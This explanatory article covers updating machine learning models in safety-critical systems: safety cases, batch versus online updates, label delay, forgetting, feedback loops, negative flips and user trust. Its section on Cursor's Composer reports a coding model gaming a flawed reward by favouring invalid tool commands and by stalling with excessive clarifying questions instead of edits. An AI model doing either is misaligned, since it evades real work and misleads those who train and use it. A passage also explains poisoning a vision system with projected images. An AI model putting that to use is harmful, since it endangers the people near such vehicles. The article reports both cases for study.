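# Updating Machine Learning Models in Safety-Critical Systems: Batch Updates and Repeated Safety Assurance

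## What does it mean to update a model and to assure its safety?

Some cars, trains, aircraft and medical devices now use machine learning models. Developers usually update these models after they enter service, because operating conditions change and developers find mistakes in the models. After each update, engineers have to establish again whether the system as a whole is acceptably safe. Most of the evidence they use describes one particular version of the model.

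A safety-critical system is one whose failure can harm its users, other people or the environment. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in the setting where it is used. No system has zero risk under this definition, and a claim of safety always refers to a particular use in a particular place.

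### A learned component and its data

A hypothetical driverless tow vehicle pulls carts of parts through a factory. A camera sends images to a pedestrian detector, which puts a box around each person, and ordinary control software brakes if a box lies on the planned path. Pedestrian detection is a familiar task in safety research. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues studied it for self-driving cars in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*.

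The detector is the learned component, meaning that nobody wrote rules for what a person looks like. It is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training automatically adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's errors on images that people have labelled. Training rarely brings the loss to zero, and even a loss of zero would not guarantee that the detector is right about the images the camera takes next month.

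Developers divide their labelled images by use. Training data drive the adjustment of the parameters. Validation data help the developers choose settings while training goes on, and test data measure the finished model on images that played no part in producing it. (In software engineering "validation" means something else, an independent assessment of whether a system serves its users' needs, as Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, point out.)

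Safety work splits the test data again. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the development team has its own internal test data but no access to a separate verification set until it considers a model fit for release. Whoever gathers the verification set should look for cases where the model might fail, so the set over-represents realistic but difficult conditions, such as a partly hidden object in fog and low light.

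Conventional components have written functional specifications. The National Academies observe that a learned component's specification is its training examples, which are incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. Changing the training data therefore also changes the specification.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Standards and regulations require one in several industries, among them nuclear energy and air traffic control. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims (called goals), the strategies that break a claim into smaller ones, the context and assumptions under which a claim holds, and the evidence at the bottom (called solutions). A much reduced tree for the factory vehicle might read:

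- Claim: version 1 of the pedestrian detector meets its safety requirements in this factory.
  - Context: descriptions of the vehicle, the detector's role in it, and the factory.
  - Assumption: the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle found the right requirements.
  - Claim: the data are good enough to build and check the detector.
    - Evidence: results of the data checks.
  - Claim: the model finds people reliably across the factory's range of lighting and clutter.
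    - Evidence: version 1's results on the verification data.
  - Claim: the model still performs well enough on the vehicle's own computer.
    - Evidence: version 1's integration tests.

When version 2 arrives, the context and the assumption may still hold. The data checks need another look if the new version used new images. The verification results and integration tests are measurements of a different set of parameters, so they no longer support the top-level claim without further argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists retraining and data refreshes among the changes that can invalidate static evidence. It proposes a "living" safety case, which its owners keep valid as the system changes, with timestamped evidence and links to earlier versions.

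### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a learned component. It runs alongside development, and each stage contributes a part of the argument. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car.

1. Safety assurance scoping settles which system, environment and role the case is about, and which of the system's safety requirements fall on the component. In the example, the detector must correctly find a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames where one stands within 80 metres.
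2. Requirements assurance turns that into quantities a developer can measure. The example uses mean average precision, a combined score for finding objects and placing boxes around them, and demands at least 0.90. The score must hold across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.
3. Data management assurance sets requirements for the data and checks them. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones.
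4. Model learning assurance records the choices made in training, tests candidate models on the internal test data and justifies the selection of one of them, including its balance between missed signs and false alarms.
5. Model verification assurance tests the chosen model on the independent verification data and, where the mathematics allows, proves properties of it. For the stop-sign detector this includes finding how much fog it takes to push the score below the requirement.
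6. Model deployment assurance shows that the component still meets its requirements once it runs on the real hardware inside the real system, and that monitoring will catch broken assumptions in service.

The numbers in the example are illustrative and don't come from a deployed car. Paterson and colleagues also leave some large questions open, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to ensure verification evidence stays valid throughout a system's life. AMLAS provides a structure for a safety argument, but people still have to judge whether the argument is good.

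It mainly covers offline supervised learning, in which a model is trained on labelled examples away from the system in operation. It also covers updates, since the assurance process in stage six applies to later deployments as well as the first. How much of the earlier stages an update must repeat depends on how the process is designed. Paterson and colleagues name continuous assurance throughout a system's life as future work.

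### The conditions under which the evidence holds

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed and approved to operate. A driver assistance system's domain might be freeways, in daytime, in good weather. The tow vehicle's could be particular aisles, a top speed, a range of light levels and a dry floor. The safety case covers operation only inside this domain, so a system should be able to recognise when it has left the domain and stop operating. The National Academies point out that if this recognition relies on a learned component, such as a network that detects fog, it will also make errors.

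Staying inside the domain is not enough, because the mix of inputs there can differ from the mix in the training and test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in operation and the data its developers used to train and test it. The National Academies give three causes: the training data may cover part of the domain poorly, they may come from simulations that differ from reality, or cases that are rare in them may become common in use. The third can happen when a hospital whose patients are mostly veterans adopts an imaging model trained at a university hospital.

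Ashmore and colleagues add failing sensors, deliberate attacks, and changes in the surroundings, including people who change their behaviour in response to the model. In the factory, workers who learn that the vehicle always stops for them may start stepping out closer in front of it. The vehicle is still in its approved aisles at its approved speed, but the conditions it was tested in have become less typical.

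A measured error rate therefore applies to a particular distribution of inputs. Much learning theory assumes that this distribution stays fixed, and the National Academies say the resulting algorithms "break down when the distribution changes". Distribution shift is one of the main reasons to update a model, but it also means that an old test set may not accurately measure the new version's error rate.

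### Why retraining is unlike a software patch

An engineer who patches conventional software can read the changed lines, trace which other parts of the program depend on them and argue that the rest behaves as before. Such arguments sometimes fail, which is why regression testing exists, but the program's structure gives the engineer a basis for making them.

Retraining gives much less. Write h_θ(x) for the detector's output on image x when its parameters have the values θ. Training on n labelled images (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) looks for values of θ that make the average error small:

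L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(h_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong output on one image. Suppose the tow vehicle keeps braking for coats on hooks, and the developers add 500 pictures of coats with the label "no person". The sum gains 500 terms, and training arrives at different values, θ′. For any other image x, if the parameters have moved only a little, the output changes by approximately

h_θ′(x) − h_θ(x) ≈ ∇_θ h_θ(x) · (θ′ − θ)

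This product of the output's sensitivity to each parameter and the distance that parameter moved need not be zero for an image without a coat, because the model uses the same parameters for every image.

The old training images still limit how the model changes to some extent, because errors on them count towards the total loss. But if every error carries the same penalty, rare cases contribute little to that total. Suppose the set contains tens of thousands of standing workers and forty crouching ones. A parameter setting that corrects the errors on 500 coats but misses ten more crouching workers lowers the total loss, so training will favour it, even though in a factory the crouching worker matters far more than the coat. The National Academies describe a general tendency for statistical learning to achieve a low overall error rate by accepting worse performance on rare cases in return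 for better performance on common ones. This explains how retraining can do such damage, but not how often it does. Developers can counteract the tendency by penalising errors in dangerous scenarios more heavily, but they cannot assume that it is absent.

The team also cannot find the damage by looking inside the network. The National Academies judge that the internals of large networks are so hard to understand that inspecting them for errors and gaps in coverage is impossible. Training also involves random steps, and Paterson and colleagues note that each model it produces is distinct, so retraining on the same data can yield a detector with different mistakes. Even copying a model can alter it. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a version with its parameters stored at lower precision, and the team has to rerun its verification on that hardware.

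Installing the new file on the vehicle is the more conventional part of an update. Ashmore and colleagues compare it to loading software onto aircraft in the field, where engineers already know to guard against corrupted files, incompatible versions and accidental loading. They found no clear counterpart in software engineering for updating a model from data collected in operation, and few methods that could provide the assurance such an update needs. Research has advanced since their 2019 survey, but this difference between installing a file and updating a model remains.

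### Two separate timings

Discussions of "continuous" updating often run together when the parameters change and when someone renews the grounds for calling the system safe.

In a batch update, developers retrain a model offline on a collected set of data and release the result as a new fixed version. Online learning changes a model's parameters during operation, as new data arrive. Most safety-critical models get batch updates, largely because an assessor can test a fixed version. Continual learning refers to training methods that let a model learn from successive data sets while keeping earlier abilities. Developers can use these methods offline to prepare a batch update or online in a running system.

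The timing of safety assurance is a separate choice from the timing of model updates. A developer can build the safety case once, renew it after each update, or try to establish in advance a guarantee that covers every change the model could undergo. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes adaptation, which changes the model, from assurance renewal, which determines whether the changed system can inherit an earlier safety claim. Successful adaptation is not evidence that the earlier claim still holds. If retraining stops a detector from braking for coats, the adaptation has succeeded, but its effect on how the detector responds to crouching workers is still unknown.

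| | Assurance once, at first release | Assurance after each update | A standing guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch updates | Later versions run on evidence about the first one. | The update-and-assurance cycle: retrain, renew the safety case, release. | Proof covers a set of permitted parameter values in advance; each new version needs a check that it lies inside. |
| Online learning | The evidence goes out of date at the first change in operation. | A renewed argument must accompany every change, perhaps many times an hour. | Proof covers every parameter value the model can reach while it learns. |

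Assuring a model's safety once is enough only if the model never changes and its surroundings continue to match those assumed in the safety case. Online learning with assurance after each update amounts to a series of small batch updates if the vehicle holds back each change until someone has checked it, because the parameters in control stay fixed between checks.

An update-and-assurance cycle is a repeated process of updating a model, renewing its safety argument, and then releasing the updated model. The cycle normally uses batch updates and may be fast, with data arriving from the fleet every day and training running every night. It differs from online learning, in which the parameters that control the vehicle change during operation, before anyone can examine their new values.

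The field's vocabulary obscures the difference between updating a model and updating its safety argument. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of safety-relevant learned components, describes continuous safety assurance as monitoring a system in operation, detecting deficits in its assurance and updating the safety case as the system or its environment changes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, uses the term "continuous recertification" for safety arguments that evolve alongside the deployed system. In both terms, "continuous" describes the upkeep of the argument, and the model may stay fixed between releases.

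A developer can sometimes renew a safety case without redoing all of it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends an impact analysis after each safety-relevant change, with targeted regression tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation of the whole system for changes to its core behaviour or its exposure to hazards. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise suggests that an update may need only local re-assurance if the component keeps its agreed interface with the rest of the system, but it describes how to decide which evidence remains valid after a change as an open problem. For the tow vehicle, an unchanged interface would mean that the detector still sends boxes in the same format, at the same rate and within the same error limits. A developer can confirm the format by inspection but has to test the new version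 to confirm the error limits.

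## Why are most models updated in batches?

Companies that build perception systems commonly store huge numbers of camera frames while the system runs and label them later for offline retraining, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues report in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024). This is slower than online learning, which could adapt the model to new conditions as they appear. Companies work this way for several reasons, including some problems with online learning that also affect batch updates. For those problems, the main advantage of a batch is that people have time to find them before release.

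### Labels arrive late, or never

Supervised training needs correct answers, and a system in operation rarely receives them with its inputs. When the tow vehicle's camera records a shape beside a rack, the detector gets no label showing whether the shape was a person. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, notes that true labels are often unavailable at runtime. Monitoring teams rely instead on indirect signs, such as a change in the inputs or in the mix of predictions. These signs can suggest that something is wrong, but they don't supply the correct answers that training requires.

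Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, measured how much accuracy models lose when labels arrive late. Their models worked through streams of images whose content changed over time. At each step, a model predicted labels for a new batch, then trained on the images from d steps earlier, whose labels had just arrived. On a data set called CLOC (Continual Localization), with 128 images per step, accuracy was 20.2% with no delay, 15.8% with a delay of 10 steps and 11.7% with a delay of 100. A delay of 10 steps, or 1,280 images, was enough to cause about half of the loss seen at 100 steps. The effect differed across the four data sets in the study, so the figures don't apply to a pedestrian detector, but the steep early drop suggests that short delays can matter.

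More computing power recovered only part of the loss. The team also tried 12 methods that use the newest images before their labels arrive, but none beat waiting for the labels when given the same amount of computation. The team's own method, which did better, searches the stored labelled images for those most similar to the newest unlabelled ones and trains on them again. This presumably helps only when the store contains similar images.

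Label delay removes much of the benefit of online learning. If labelling takes six weeks, a model that updates its parameters every second is still learning from the conditions of six weeks ago. Batch updates have the same delay, but it matters less because their developers already wait between updates.

Some labels never arrive because clinicians act on the model's predictions. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates an alert that advises clinicians against ordering a laboratory test when a model is confident about the result. If clinicians always follow the advice, labels arrive only for patients about whom the model was unsure, and developers can't see when a confident prediction was wrong. Real clinicians ignore some alerts, but their choices may depend on information missing from the patient's record, so developers can't easily correct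 for the missing labels afterwards. The paper's remedy is to make the selection partly random, so that whether a label is missing depends only on the model's output and a random number generator.

### Learning from wrong labels

A system can avoid the wait by using its own outputs as labels. Suppose the tow vehicle's detector misses a crouching worker and the vehicle labels the image "no person". Training on that image makes the detector more confident in the same error.

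Retraining a model on its own predictions doesn't always make it worse. *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (2020) reports that models retrained on a careful selection of such predictions generally did better on unfamiliar data than models that were never updated. The method also tries to correct wrong labels.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives a reason to be cautious about such averages. In its experiment, an image classifier was retrained 90 times as its training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images, many of them labelled by earlier versions of the classifier. Average accuracy rose by 2.4% when the classifier supplied half of the labels and by 1.6% when it supplied 80%. Over the same rounds, the classifier labelled more and more images as dogs, and this bias grew faster when it supplied more of the labels. The two papers are compatible because a rising average can hide a growing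 fault, as it could with the crouching workers in the factory.

Developers who update models in batches can have people check a sample of the labels and can test the retrained model on independent data before anyone relies on it. With online learning, the model is already in use when it changes. Some methods make online learning safer, but they have their own requirements. For example, *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (2021) offers a guarantee for clinical risk scores that assumes someone can measure the true outcomes. The guarantee covers average performance over time, so the updated model may still do worse than the original at times.

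### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. It follows from the way training works. When developers retrain on their whole archive, the old images stay in the sum L(θ) that training tries to make small. A simple online learner takes a step that reduces the loss on the newest data only:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L_new(θ)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The loss on the old data then changes by approximately

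L_old(θ′) − L_old(θ) ≈ −η ∇L_old(θ) · ∇L_new(θ)

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and the errors on the old data shrink too. If they point against each other, every step that reduces error on the new data increases it on the old. The update rule doesn't contain L_old, so it can't detect this increase. For example, a tow vehicle that spent a month on night shifts could adapt well to dark aisles but become worse at finding people in daylight.

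The usual remedy is experience replay, which mixes stored old examples into each training step. Botos and colleagues used it in their baseline, with a memory of 524,288 images that discards the oldest first. At 128 images per step, the memory holds images from the last 4,096 steps, so anything that appears less often than that can drop out. A vehicle that learned on board would have to carry such a memory, and someone would have to decide what to keep in it.

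Clinical research offers some support for keeping all the old data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models degrade, describes a study in which retraining on the full historical record was more robust than incremental updates on recent data. But that study was about feedback loops, so it doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting.

A batch update can also make a model lose some of what it learned earlier, if developers save effort by training the existing model on new images alone. But they can still run the old verification tests before releasing the updated model.

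### Models that change their own future data

Actions based on a model's outputs change later outcomes. In a hypothetical example, a risk score correctly gives a group of patients a 40% chance of emergency admission under ordinary care. Doctors act on the score, and their treatment lowers the rate to 20%. A new model trained on these records predicts a 20% risk for such patients. If it replaces the old model, doctors may treat the group less, and admissions may rise again. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses this mistake under the name "naive model replacement".

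Developers want recent data, but the existing model has influenced all of it. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) uses the example of EuroSCORE2, an existing heart risk score. A new score fitted directly to population data would estimate a patient's risk after a doctor had seen the old score and perhaps acted on it. The paper argues that safe updating needs current records of care given without the score. A hospital could get these from a hold-out set, a group of patients whose doctors receive no score, but if the score is useful, those patients go without its benefit. Some researchers propose modelling the effect of the treatment mathematically instead.

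Vehicles have a similar problem. If the tow vehicle saves only the frames around its emergency stops, the next training set will not include the people it failed to detect.

Batch updating makes it easier to trace how a model's predictions have contaminated its training data, because developers know which fixed version was in use when each record was created. It does not prevent the contamination, and naive model replacement is itself a batch update. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that feedback effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time. By then, an online learner could have updated thousands of times on contaminated data.

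### Poisoned training data

An attacker can poison a model by planting examples in its training data. If a system learns during operation from whatever its sensors record, anyone who can stand in front of its camera can plant such examples.

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) drew on a full-access investigation of deployed machine learning systems with millions of users. They focused on attacks on a model's inputs, but the attacks they describe are also relevant to poisoning. They cite researchers who made an autonomous vehicle stop or leave its lane by projecting false images onto and around a road. If such a vehicle also learned from its camera, the projections could alter its parameters, and the damage would outlast the attack. Filtering out such images automatically is difficult because the large image collections used for training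 do not distinguish printed or projected objects from real ones.

Collecting data before training lets developers look for suspicious images, check where they came from and throw them out. Nobody can look closely at millions of frames, and a poisoned image may look ordinary, so some attacks will get through. Evtimov and colleagues treat perfect security as usually impossible and aim to make attacks require more resources, which inspecting the data helps to do.

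### A fleet of different systems

Suppose a manufacturer has 200 tow vehicles and each runs for 1,000 hours. If they all use the same version of the detector, the manufacturer has 200,000 hours of experience with it. If each vehicle learns from its own surroundings, the manufacturer has 1,000 hours with each of 200 detectors, and each detector's parameters change during those hours. The manufacturer would also learn less from an accident in one factory about the risk in the others.

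Running the same model in every vehicle has the disadvantage that all of them share its blind spots. In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues listed monitoring and controlling diversity across a fleet as an open challenge.

Local differences also affect the people who work with a system. In *Validation of Continuously Learning AI/ML Systems in Medical Devices* (2020), Haimerl considered an intensive care monitor that learns from local patients and sounds an alarm when a patient is in danger. Staff get used to how their own monitor behaves. A nurse who arrives from another unit, where the monitor has learned something else, may trust the alarms too much or too little. This can happen even when every unit's alarms have become more accurate. Haimerl argued from scenarios and did not measure how often it happens.

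### Slow assessment of a fixed item

Assessors examine one fixed version at a time, and the work is slow. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) reports that railway operators update released software only at intervals of several months or years because reassessment takes a long time.

Zeller and colleagues at Siemens expect learned components to need changes more often than this, because unanticipated anomalies will appear in operation, the surroundings will change, and new laws may require additional tests. They work on obstacle detection for driverless trains, where no data set can cover every object that might be on the track.

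Regulation of medical devices has also centred on a fixed version. The usability standard for medical devices, for example, requires a final evaluation with the final version or an equivalent one, which is hard to reconcile with a device that keeps changing. Automating the assessment of updates would shorten the wait, but Haimerl doubted that automatic checks can cover everything an assessor considers. A program can confirm that the intensive care monitor's alarms have become more accurate, but it can't easily confirm that patients are safer, because staff who trust the alarms more may watch the patients less.

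In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues listed 12 assurance methods for deployment, only two of which supported updating. One was managing the changeover, for example by parking the vehicle first or by updating a backup channel while the other channel stays in control. The other was controlling diversity across the fleet. Neither method could establish whether the retrained model was safe. Ashmore and colleagues suggested that the market might explain the shortage of methods, since few if any manufacturers had large numbers of such systems in use.

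That count is now out of date. AMLAS and a learning assurance process from the European aviation regulator both appeared afterwards, and Zeller and colleagues reviewed these and several other proposals. They found that some followed the V-model, a development scheme that pairs each design stage with a later test stage, and did not allow for repeated releases. The process Zeller and colleagues propose allows for them by linking development, safety assessment and operation in a loop, but it is an outline, and they list automating several of its tests as an unsolved problem. Methods for updating the model itself have also multiplied, including the online risk scores and delayed-label training described above, but assurance that can keep up with them is still at an earlier stage.

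### The cost of waiting

A fixed version can become less accurate before its replacement is ready. Naveed and colleagues call this gradual decline "model performance decay". Causes include distribution shift in the inputs and changes in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. That relationship would change, for example, if the factory issued new uniforms that look like the covers on its machines.

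The 2025 review of medical models describes a simulation of sepsis prediction through events such as the COVID-19 pandemic, in which retrained models outperformed those left unchanged. The experiment by Botos and colleagues shows how much outdated labels can reduce a model's performance, but their models kept training throughout, so it didn't measure a frozen model. Neither result shows how quickly a safety-critical model loses accuracy in service, which a developer would need to know to plan updates. The medical review also notes that retraining requires good labels and a full round of validation, which may be impractical in a busy clinic.

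Known faults also stay in service between releases. Evtimov and colleagues found that vulnerabilities in deployed models "often persist for long periods of time", partly because other software depended on the model's outputs having a particular distribution. Some systems that processed stored outputs had to keep the old version running beside the new one until the new one had produced enough data. The team recommended leaving the model unchanged and surrounding it with separate defences that engineers could change more quickly. The tow vehicle's operators could do something similar by lowering its speed or closing an aisle until the next version is ready.

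### An illustrative update interval

A simple calculation shows how the cost of assurance affects the interval between updates. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Let A be the cost of assuring one update. Suppose that the harm from an ageing model starts at zero after each release and grows steadily, so that t weeks later it costs kt per week. Over an interval of T weeks this adds up to kT²/2. Adding A and dividing by T gives the average weekly cost:

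C(T) = A/T + kT/2

A short interval makes the first term large and a long one makes the second term large. The cost is lowest where the slope is zero:

−A/T² + k/2 = 0, so T = √(2A/k)

With A = 40 and k = 0.2, the best interval is √400 = 20 weeks. If better methods cut A to 10, the best interval falls to √100 = 10 weeks.

| Weeks between updates | Average weekly cost with A = 40 | Average weekly cost with A = 10 |
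|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 5 | 4.25 |

Cutting the assurance cost to a quarter halves both the best interval and the lowest average cost. The curve is also fairly flat near its minimum, so with A = 40, updating twice or half as often as the ideal raises the average cost by only 25%.

The largest omission is safety requirements, which set limits that a developer may not exceed to save money. If the loss must never exceed m, and labels arrive d weeks late so that each new version is already d weeks behind, the interval T must satisfy k(T + d) ≤ m. With k = 0.2, m = 3 and d = 5, the developer must update at least every 10 weeks, even if updating every 20 weeks would be cheaper.

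The formula also assumes steady drift, but a new machine or a change of uniform can suddenly make a model worse. If the loss rises quickly and then levels off, an expensive update may never be worth its cost by this formula. The formula leaves out the new errors that each release can introduce, unless the developer adds their expected cost to A. Developers should fix a known dangerous fault without waiting for the scheduled update.

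### Fast retraining outside safety-critical use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains models on its users' behaviour several times a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more of a numerical reward. In a simplified version of Cursor's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for a suggestion is

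0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training favours a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The training calculation works only with data from the version being improved, so Cursor has to release each new version to collect data for the next step. In 2025 a round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain contrasts this with most language model providers, which release a named model every few months.

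*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (the small pieces of text a language model processes) from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, calculates new parameters and runs a set of tests. If the tests show no significant regressions, it releases the new version. The whole process takes about five hours.

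Both loops release discrete versions, despite the words "online" and "real-time" in the titles. The parameters stay fixed while users work with a version, and Composer's versions are tested before release, so these are very fast batch updates. In the formula above, A is tiny because the tests run automatically, users supply feedback without extra labelling, and a programmer can reject a bad edit.

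Even so, faulty feedback got into Composer's training. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid tool command. Training therefore favoured invalid commands on tasks the model would probably fail, because they avoided a negative reward. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed the excessive questions through monitoring and changed the reward.

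Users currently respond to most of Composer's edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as the model takes on longer tasks. If so, Cursor would face some of the label delay that developers of vehicles and medical devices already face.

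## What does evidence about the old model say about the new one?

When a developer retrains a model, nearly all the available test results and operating experience come from the old version. How much of this evidence applies to the new version depends on where the two behave differently.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose the tow vehicle's developers run both versions of the pedestrian detector on the same 10,000 test cases. The old version gets 9,500 right. The new version corrects 300 of the old version's 500 errors but makes 200 new ones.

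| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

Accuracy on 10,000 cases rises from 95% to 96%, yet half of the new version's errors are on cases the old version got right. The two accuracy scores are not enough to show this, because a version that fixed 100 errors and introduced none would also score 96%.

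Suppose 250 of the test cases show a worker crouching in the vehicle's path, and the old version found 240 of them. If all 200 negative flips fall in this group and the new version fixes none of the old misses, it finds only 40, and the miss rate for crouching workers rises from 4% to 84%. The 300 corrections might all be coats on hooks that the old version mistook for people, which only made the vehicle brake unnecessarily. The new version would then be more accurate overall but far more likely to let the vehicle hit someone.

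Developers therefore need to know how many flips there are and which hazard each one relates to. Koopman and Widen similarly argue that lower average risk is not enough if automated vehicles transfer risk onto vulnerable groups. Updates can also weaken a model's resistance to attack. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes "robustness negative flips", which a comparison on ordinary test images would miss.

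### How often retraining causes them

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured negative flips in image classifiers. They trained two networks of the same design on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random starting values. Both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the validation images. If the flips split equally, replacing one network with the other would produce negative flips on 5.2% of the images with no gain in accuracy.

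Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with a much more accurate one still caused negative flips (inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) on about 3% of images. Starting the new model from the old one's parameters didn't prevent negative flips either.

Successive versions of a model make some of the same errors. If the two detectors in the worked example made errors independently, the expected number of negative flips would be 0.95 × 0.04 × 10,000 = 380. The actual number, 200, is about 53% of that. Yan and colleagues found a ratio of about 30% for two training runs of a smaller network. An old test result therefore gives some information about the new model's errors, but much less than it would if retraining never turned a correct answer into an error.

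### Training for fewer negative flips

One way to keep a new model close to an old one is distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Ordinary distillation also copies the old model's mistakes. Yan and colleagues proposed focal distillation, which gives extra weight to imitation on images that the old model got right. It adds this penalty to the training loss:

λ · Σᵢ [α + β · rᵢ] · D(new output on xᵢ, old output on xᵢ)

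Here rᵢ is 1 if the old model was right about image i and 0 otherwise, D measures the distance between the two outputs, and λ, α and β set the strength of the penalty. The method worked best when α was 1 and β was between 5 and 10. With α at zero, so that the new model imitated only correct answers, it did much worse. These were the results when the team trained the smaller network twice:

| Training method | Negative flips, % of all images | New model's error rate, % |
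|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | 6.44 | 30.29 |
| Extra weight on images the old model got right | 5.72 | 29.34 |
| Ordinary distillation | 3.90 | 31.12 |
| Focal distillation | 2.35 | 30.47 |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | 1.70 | 25.98 |

An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, gave the best result. However, both the old and the new version had to be ensembles, with 16 times as many parameters to run. Yan and colleagues considered this impractical for large systems, and the same difficulty would arise on a vehicle's onboard computer.

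Focal distillation helped much less when the new model had to learn extra categories. Going from 500 categories to 1,000 caused 8.05% negative flips without distillation and 7.07% with the better form of it. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case, which would arise if the tow vehicle's detector had to start recognising forklifts as well as people. Extra categories shrink the margin, the gap between the score for the correct category and the score for its nearest rival, so a small change can cause the model to misclassify an image.

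Their method adds a bonus to the scores of the new categories during training and removes it afterwards. Because the old categories get no bonus, the network has to learn wider margins for them. The network also imitates both the old model and a separately trained new one. On ImageNet, the method cut negative flips from 9.15% to 6.09%, while the overall error rate barely changed (32.88% without it and 32.76% with it).

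Researchers have tried other approaches. *RAGFlip* (2026) describes how Schumann and colleagues mix the old and new models' parameters. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that cap negative flips during training, and others that keep the old model running and choose between or combine the two models' predictions for each input.

Choosing between versions in operation is hard because nobody knows which one is right. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs of negative flips in language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence picked out negative flips fairly well among questions the old model had answered correctly. The probability that a random flip had lower confidence than a random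 non-flip was 0.82 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Across all questions, as in real use, that probability fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In one case this caught 40% of the negative flips, but it also lost some of the new model's corrections. Only one of the three cases they discuss in detail had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

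None of these training methods eliminated negative flips in the experiments. They can make an update less disruptive, but a safety case still needs evidence about the flips that remain.

### People who have learned the old model's errors

People who work with a model learn when to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a 95% accurate system to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then releases a 98% accurate version that makes errors on elderly patients, but she keeps trusting its predictions for them.

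The team tested this effect in an online game. Paid workers judged whether 150 objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could also get the right answer without the AI, but earned nothing for it. The AI's errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as failing on blue squares. After 75 objects, the researchers switched to a version that was right 85% of the time. Workers scored lower than they would have with no update if the new version made errors in unfamiliar places, and higher if it introduced no new errors.

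The payments show how this can happen. Suppose the old version fails on 20 of 100 objects. A worker who knows exactly which 20 accepts the other 80 recommendations and earns $3.20. If the new version's 15 errors all fall among those 80, a worker who still accepts them earns 65 × $0.04 − 15 × $0.16 = $0.20. If the 15 errors all fall among the old 20, the worker still earns $3.20 and can reach $3.40 by learning which five the AI now gets right.

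Scores stabilised again as workers learned the new pattern, but factory workers might learn it through near misses. The game was also designed to prevent anyone from becoming an expert at the task itself, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for a doctor or a trained driver.

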